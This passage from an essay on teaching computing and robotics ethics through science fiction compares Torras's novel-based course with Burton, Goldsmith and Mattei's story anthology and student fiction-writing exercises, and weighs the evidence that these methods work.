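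Falomir also changed a question in Torras's guide about whether robots may be designed to generate "reliance". In *Session 1*, she replaced that word with "addiction", which makes the question much easier to answer. Hardly anybody would defend addiction, but a robot that helps people out of bed is useful only if they can rely on it.

The University of Bremen's module catalogue lists *Ethics in Social Robotics* for every semester and sets no prerequisites, so even first-semester students could take it. The catalogue also includes the ethics that might emerge from a future robot consciousness, but Falomir's page excludes this topic, as Torras's guide does.

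Torras has also adapted the material for schools. Torras (2024) listed a free guide to the Catalan edition from Pagès Editors in slides for a talk marking 25 years of Catalonia's Òmnia network. The guide is for the last two years of compulsory secondary school, when pupils are about 14 to 16, and for the *Batxillerat*, the two years before university. It comes with a presentation of 24 ethical questions but follows the novel's chapters instead of the six themes. The chapter order suits a class reading the whole book. The university guide includes excerpts that a teacher can use to run a session.

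In her 2024 review article, Torras also refers teachers to a transcription of the course "as delivered at a summer school", which is the chapter by Torras and Ludescher on her AI school tutorial. The chapter contains much less than a full course, because its first part is about how science and science fiction inspire each other and only its second is about teaching ethics. It is most useful for the audience's questions and Torras's answers, which show teachers what objections to expect.

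None of these accounts contains an evaluation of what students learned. Falomir's page has no enrolment figures, results or student feedback. In the *Dilemata* article, Torras wrote that materials based on science fiction "have proven very effective" in engaging students in roboethics courses. She cited the American teachers Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei but gave no data from her own course. Her 2024 review has no student results either.

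Engaging students is only part of what Torras wants to achieve. They might enjoy arguing about Craft and still fail to notice a manipulative default setting in their own software. To find out whether the course helps them notice such things, a teacher would have to test them before and after it, and preferably also test a group that discussed the same questions without the novel.

### Eight categories and some dated material

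In the 2024 review, Torras drew on her experience of developing and teaching the course to sort the ethical issues across social robotics into eight categories, each based on a question she chose. Five concern the interaction between a robot and its user: human dignity, human autonomy, robot transparency, emotional bonding, and privacy and safety. The other three, justice, freedom and responsibility, concern society at large. She counts all eight questions among the course's 24, but the guide does not include the responsibility question, which is about deploying robots responsibly towards society and future generations. None of the eight comes from the sessions on appearance or the workplace.

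The guide groups its discussion of robots mainly by where people meet them, while the review groups it by what is at stake. The review splits up the opening session's discussion of control. It puts the dieter example and the three design options under autonomy, and the three degrees of paternalism under freedom, along with state surveillance.

On freedom, Torras adds the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of constraints from other people, and positive freedom, the capacity to choose the reasons for one's choices. This distinction would fit well in the session on Craft. His robots don't have to forbid their owners anything, so they could leave negative freedom almost intact. But an owner has less say over his own reasons when his robot selects the stimuli he receives.

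The review also covers subjects that the guide barely mentions, such as the environmental sustainability of robots and the higher error rates of face recognition for minorities underrepresented in the data. The guide's arrangement is probably still better for a first course, because students can picture a classroom or a hospital ward more easily than a category like transparency.

However, some of the guide's contents have dated. Apart from the novel, Torras cites nothing later than 2017. For the workplace session, she relies on a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that about 47% of US employment was at risk of automation, with lower risk for well-paid and highly educated workers. Frey and Osborne were estimating how many jobs machines might be able to do, not forecasting unemployment.

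In a ranking based on the study, telemarketing had the highest risk, and jobs in community and social services had the lowest. More than a decade later, students could compare the ranking with what has happened to employment in both.

Torras called the question about intellectual property "a far-fetched speculative issue". Her example from the novel is ROBco, which gives Leo hints that help him solve a problem. Many students now get similar hints from AI programs when they write code or essays, so a teacher could start by asking who deserves credit for their last assignment.

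## Other teachers of computer ethics who use science fiction

To support her approach, Torras most often cites the course "Science Fiction and Computer Ethics". Emanuelle Burton, who has a doctorate in religion and literature, developed it with the computer scientists Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei. By August 2018 it had run five times at the University of Kentucky and twice at the University of Illinois Chicago.

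### How they teach a story

The course described by Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei in *How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction* (2018) opens with a quick tour of ethical theories and the ACM and IEEE codes of ethics. Students disagree about how useful the codes are, but nearly all conclude that a code alone would not be enough to resolve a hard problem. They then spend several weeks on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. For each theory, they discuss a demanding text in one class and a short story in another, analysing the story in the theory's terms. Later classes deal with surveillance, social media and self-driving cars. Two of the stories are about robots that look after ageing parents with dementia, which is Torras's own subject.

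The article includes teaching materials for "Here-and-Now" by Ken Liu, who trained as a computer scientist. Aaron, a schoolboy, uses an app that lets anyone anonymously offer a bounty for information. He enjoys collecting bounties until he recognises his father's licence plate in one request. His mother suspects an affair and is using the app to find out.

Students receive the story with a "story frame", a short introduction followed by questions, such as whether it matters that requests are anonymous and why the app calls the payment a "bounty" and not a fee. Each student then writes a description of the story in the language of one assigned theory. It covers the central problem, what people stand to gain or lose, who can act, what that character does and what the theory would recommend instead. Students also say what they think the ending argues, but not yet whether they agree.

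The class spends 20 to 30 minutes on Aaron before moving on to the app in general. The teacher has a list of details to bring up if the students settle on an answer too quickly. For example, if they see only an invasion of Aaron's privacy, the teacher might point out that his mother has lost some of his trust.

Burton and her colleagues find that computing students are drawn first to utilitarianism, perhaps because it looks like a calculation, and that they often fail to count everyone affected. A student asked about replacing factory workers with robots may count the gains to owners, shareholders and customers but forget the workers. Describing the same situation in terms of duties or character makes the workers harder to overlook.

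Fiction also keeps the discussion from becoming personal. Burton and her colleagues take this point from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that readers care about the characters but are free of the jealousies and loyalties that distort their thinking about their own lives. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei give an example in *Using "The Machine Stops" for Teaching Ethics*. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story, people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a machine for everything, so a class can discuss isolation and dependence on technology without mentioning computer games, which many students would feel they had to defend.

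"Here-and-Now" itself suggests a drawback of distance, which can make harm easy to ignore. Aaron often wonders why somebody wants a piece of information, but he doesn't ask whether he should supply it until a request concerns his own family. Students therefore have to connect the story at some point with things they use or might build, and the later classes on current technology give them a chance to do so.

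### What "proven very effective" rests on

Torras's claim that such materials "have proven very effective" rests on the 2018 article, which contains no test of what students learned. The article calls the course successful because enrolments rose until it was full, evaluations were high, anonymous comments were positive, and the authors won teaching awards and were invited to speak about it. This is reasonable evidence that students liked the course, and Torras claimed only that the materials engage students. But "proven" is too strong, since nobody compared the course with one that used no fiction.

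*Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* (2015), by Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, reports evaluations from 22 of the 29 students who took the course at Kentucky in the spring of 2013. On a four-point scale, the students gave average ratings of 3.9 for the overall value of the course, 3.7 for having learned to respect viewpoints different from their own, and 3.6 for being better able to analyse information, although the published counts for that last item add up to 24 answers from 22 students. The three authors advised taking all course evaluations "with a grain of salt" and wanted to see results from other teachers and universities.

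Two years later they were less cautious. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), written with Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers and Toby Walsh, they concluded that science fiction "achieves better student learning, retention, and understanding". They called this their position and supported it there by saying that the course had been popular.

Their own standard for an ethics course is much higher. In the 2018 article, they imagine a student who gets 100% in the exam but then ignores the ethical consequences of their work. They would say the course had failed for that student, even though the student might well have given it top marks.

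### A story instead of a case study

The three wrote the textbook *Computing and Technology Ethics* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2023) with Cory Siler and Sara-Jo Swiatek. It combines chapters on ethical theories, knowledge, privacy, society and professional ethics with an anthology of twelve stories. A separate guide helps instructors teach each story. Burton explained in the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Alumnae Publish on Computing and Technology Ethics* that it is needed because many people who teach computing ethics trained as computer scientists and have no background in ethics or the humanities.

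The stories largely take the place of case studies, short accounts of real or invented situations that ethics teachers commonly use. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Computer Science Ethics using Science Fiction*, argue that because the writer of a case study has already framed the problem, the reader can skip one of the hardest parts of ethics, which is noticing that there is a problem. In a good story, the ethical problem arises while the characters are busy with their own goals and worries. The characters also have personalities, so students can see why somebody might make a bad decision.

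The argument is persuasive, but a teacher can easily lose the advantage. The frame for "Here-and-Now" tells students that Aaron has to confront how much information is worth, so they know what to look for before they start. Anyone who reads a story for an ethics class expects an ethical problem anyway. The instructors' guide, summarised in MIT Press's *Computing and Technology Ethics*, warns against the temptation to treat a story as a container for abstract ideas and "shake it down for content".

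Torras gives students more direction by setting four questions on each group of scenes. A class that reads only the scenes in her teacher's guide gets something close to a set of case studies, although with better characters. The students in Bremen who read the whole novel had more chance to notice problems for themselves.

Case studies can also leave more for students to find. *Comparison of "Typical" vs. Open Ended Ethics Case Studies in First-Year Engineering* examined whether groups of students perceived ethical issues differently when given either short cases about a single issue or a large, open-ended case. If openness is what helps, a long and messy real case might do much of what a story does. In AIhub's 2023 interview *Computing and Technology Ethics*, the textbook's authors said that case studies have their place and that the book points readers to many of them.

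There seems to be no study that compares students taught through fiction with similar students taught through case studies. Even research on the effectiveness of case studies in engineering ethics is "underdeveloped", according to Bombaerts, Doulougeri and colleagues (2021), who compared two ways of using cases in *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course*. The claim that stories work better therefore still rests on arguments about what reading is like.

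### Six courses with the same textbook

The 2026 paper is an experience report, an account by teachers of how their own courses went, usually without a comparison group. It covers six universities in the United States and Canada. The courses differ a great deal, from a required course for computing students in Chicago to a first-year writing course for future engineers at Simmons University in Boston. Three teachers gave figures or proportions:

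- **Illinois Chicago:** Roughly 75% of students reported more empathy or compassion towards other people, either in their final reflection or in a course evaluation. Burton and her colleagues do not say how many students this was.
- **Tulane:** Students gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 for how well the course materials and worksheets helped them learn. Of the 98 who completed evaluations, in a class of 150, 35 praised the readings and worksheets in optional comments.
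- **Carleton:** The average score in teaching evaluations was 4.73 out of 5.

The Chicago figure is the most interesting because the course is compulsory, so the figure is not limited to students who chose to read science fiction. But the students wrote their final reflections for a teacher whose stated aims included compassion, so they had a fair idea of what the teacher hoped to read.

The two ratings are less informative about fiction because both courses included other work. At Tulane, students used the textbook for only two weeks of a course that also covered the history of computing and some programming, and they read one story from it. At Carleton, students spent half the course on debates and projects, and the teacher added technical material of his own.

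The complaints are more informative, since teachers have little reason to exaggerate them. A few students in Chicago found the course "too much like an English class", and some struggled with the reading, particularly non-native English speakers. Their teacher now assigns 8 to 12 pages per class. In Kentucky, many students read the stories but not the textbook, even though the library had paid for their access. One student there did not understand how the readings related to computer science.

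Some stories contain graphic scenes, including a sexual assault, and fiction may provide no distance for a student who has lived through something similar. The teacher at Michigan-Flint skipped such scenes in class when necessary and wanted the book to warn students about them. He also pointed out that a class cannot understand a story about an assault without discussing the assault.

At Simmons, students wanted a system that would tell them what was right or wrong, which the teachers deliberately refuse to provide. Some students were also frustrated when stories contrived grey areas. That complaint is harder to dismiss, because a writer can arrange a plot so that no choice is good, while some real questions, such as whether to build a racist robot, have clear answers.

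Self-reports can show that a course is workable, that many students enjoy it and where it causes trouble, but not that students became better at ethics or that the stories were responsible if they did. Small-group discussion is an obvious alternative explanation for any improvement. At Simmons, almost all students liked the student-led discussions, but they had mixed views of the short stories.

The teachers are not neutral either. Those in Chicago and Kentucky and at Tulane also wrote the textbook. The Carleton teacher did not, so his high rating is some evidence that the book can work for other teachers, although he co-wrote the report.

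A few researchers on similar courses have collected other evidence. *Building Better Worlds* reports a survey of students from several terms, which helps to rule out the effect of one unusually keen class, but the results still depend on students' own judgement. In *Ethical Development Through the Use of Fiction in a Project-Based Engineering Program*, engineering students read Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and wrote reflections, which the researchers coded for values. Looking at what students write is a better start than asking whether they liked the book. A teacher could also test students before and after the course by giving them an unfamiliar design with no questions attached and counting the ethical problems they find.

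### One novel or twelve stories

Torras groups her novel with two books by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Illah Nourbakhsh that also use science fiction to teach technology students. MIT Press published all three, as well as the textbook by Burton and her colleagues.

| Book | Fiction | Written by | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Vestigial Heart* | One novel | Torras | Debate on the ethics of social robots |
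| *Computing and Technology Ethics* | Twelve short stories | Contemporary authors, including Ken Liu and Elizabeth Bear | A full course on computing ethics |
| *Robotics Through Science Fiction* | Six classic short stories | Isaac Asimov, Vernor Vinge, Brian Aldiss and Philip K. Dick | Explaining the principles of AI and robotics |
| *Robot Futures* | Scenarios of possible futures | Nourbakhsh | Debate on the social consequences of robots |

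Unlike the others, Murphy's book treats ethics as only one topic among several. She uses the stories to explain subjects such as machine learning, telepresence and how to test a robot. Each story has a note to read beforehand and a discussion to read afterwards. The book would suit a teacher who wants to bring some ethics into a technical course.

Nourbakhsh, like Torras, wrote his own fiction. His subjects include online marketing, flying toys that track people's gaze, and robots that let someone be present on several continents. He also describes an alternative in which robots give communities more power, which may help a class that is tired of dystopias. Torras notes that Nourbakhsh was not explicitly trying to teach, so a teacher would have to supply more of the questions.

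The choice between Torras's novel and the anthology depends mostly on the course. With a novel, students get to know one world and see the consequences of earlier decisions, as when Doctor Craft switches off the robot that might have saved him. Torras's novel also covers care, education and work with social robots in far more depth than a few short stories could. But a student who dislikes the book has to keep reading it for the whole course, and 31 chapters are a lot for the kind of reader who struggled in Chicago.

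With an anthology, a teacher can drop a story that fails or has dated, or use just one, as at Tulane. Students also read a dozen writers' ideas about what matters, whereas Torras wrote the novel, chose the questions and supplied the hints for answering them. The anthology is probably the safer choice for a general computing degree, but the novel is better for a course on social robots, ideally with a story or two by somebody who disagrees with Torras.

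Influence seems to have run only from the American teachers to Torras. She took some of her aims from them as well as her evidence. Her wish not to unify students' views echoes Burton and colleagues in 2015, who were "not attempting to unify the field around a particular value system". They do not mention her in their 2018 article or in the text of their 2026 report, and none of the twelve stories in their textbook is hers. Their results therefore support the general idea of teaching ethics through fiction, but they are not evidence about her novel or her teacher's guide.

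### Students as writers

Other teachers ask students to invent the fiction. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder created the "Black Mirror Writers Room" exercise, named after the television series that Torras also recommends. Small groups choose an issue such as algorithmic bias, imagine how the technology might develop, decide whose story would best show the harm, and pitch an episode. They then discuss how to prevent what they have imagined, a step called the "Light Mirror". This puts into practice Torras's advice on teaching dystopias.

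Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, interviewed 12 university instructors who had used this exercise or a similar one. One group of students had invented a home assistant whose rules became so rigid that it imprisoned its owner. The instructors found the exercise fun and a good way for students to combine what they had learned. One machine learning instructor valued it because it spared him from lecturing on ethics, which he was reluctant to do. The researchers recruited people who had publicly shared their use of the exercise or who answered an appeal on social media, so they probably heard from enthusiasts. They did not interview students.

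Even these instructors saw problems. Some students did not know the series. One instructor worried about asking a class to imagine secret police with facial recognition when some students might come from countries where this already happens. Another warned that people speculate from their own experience and can repeat stereotypes. Several of the specific examples the instructors described involved gender, but none involved race. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) have since used the exercise in workshops based on Afrofuturist design, where participants criticised existing systems and imagined liberating alternatives.

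At Delft University of Technology, Lavinia Marin tried a more structured version with 19 master's students taking an elective on science fiction and technology. In *Reflecting on values in technological innovation through science fiction narrative mapping*, Marin (2025) describes how groups of three or four drew a card with an opening incident, such as a meteor shower that damages a spacecraft's solar panels, and mapped out a plot. While plotting, they drew an emotion and a value to work into the story. They also had to write a desirable, an undesirable and a plausible ending, judged by that value.

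The students wrote decent plots but mostly lost sight of the ethics. Their desirable endings were happy ones for the characters, and in the undesirable endings everybody died. One group took "human well-being" to mean a visit to a spa. In a survey about three weeks later, only one student mentioned the exercise, and said it had too many steps and too little time for reflection. A workshop for educators on the future of teaching went much better. Marin thinks this may be because the educators were more experienced and the situations were close to their own work.

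Marin acknowledges that her assessment so far has been unsystematic. She now plans to give students all the cards at the start, define the values on them, and survey participants before and after the workshop.
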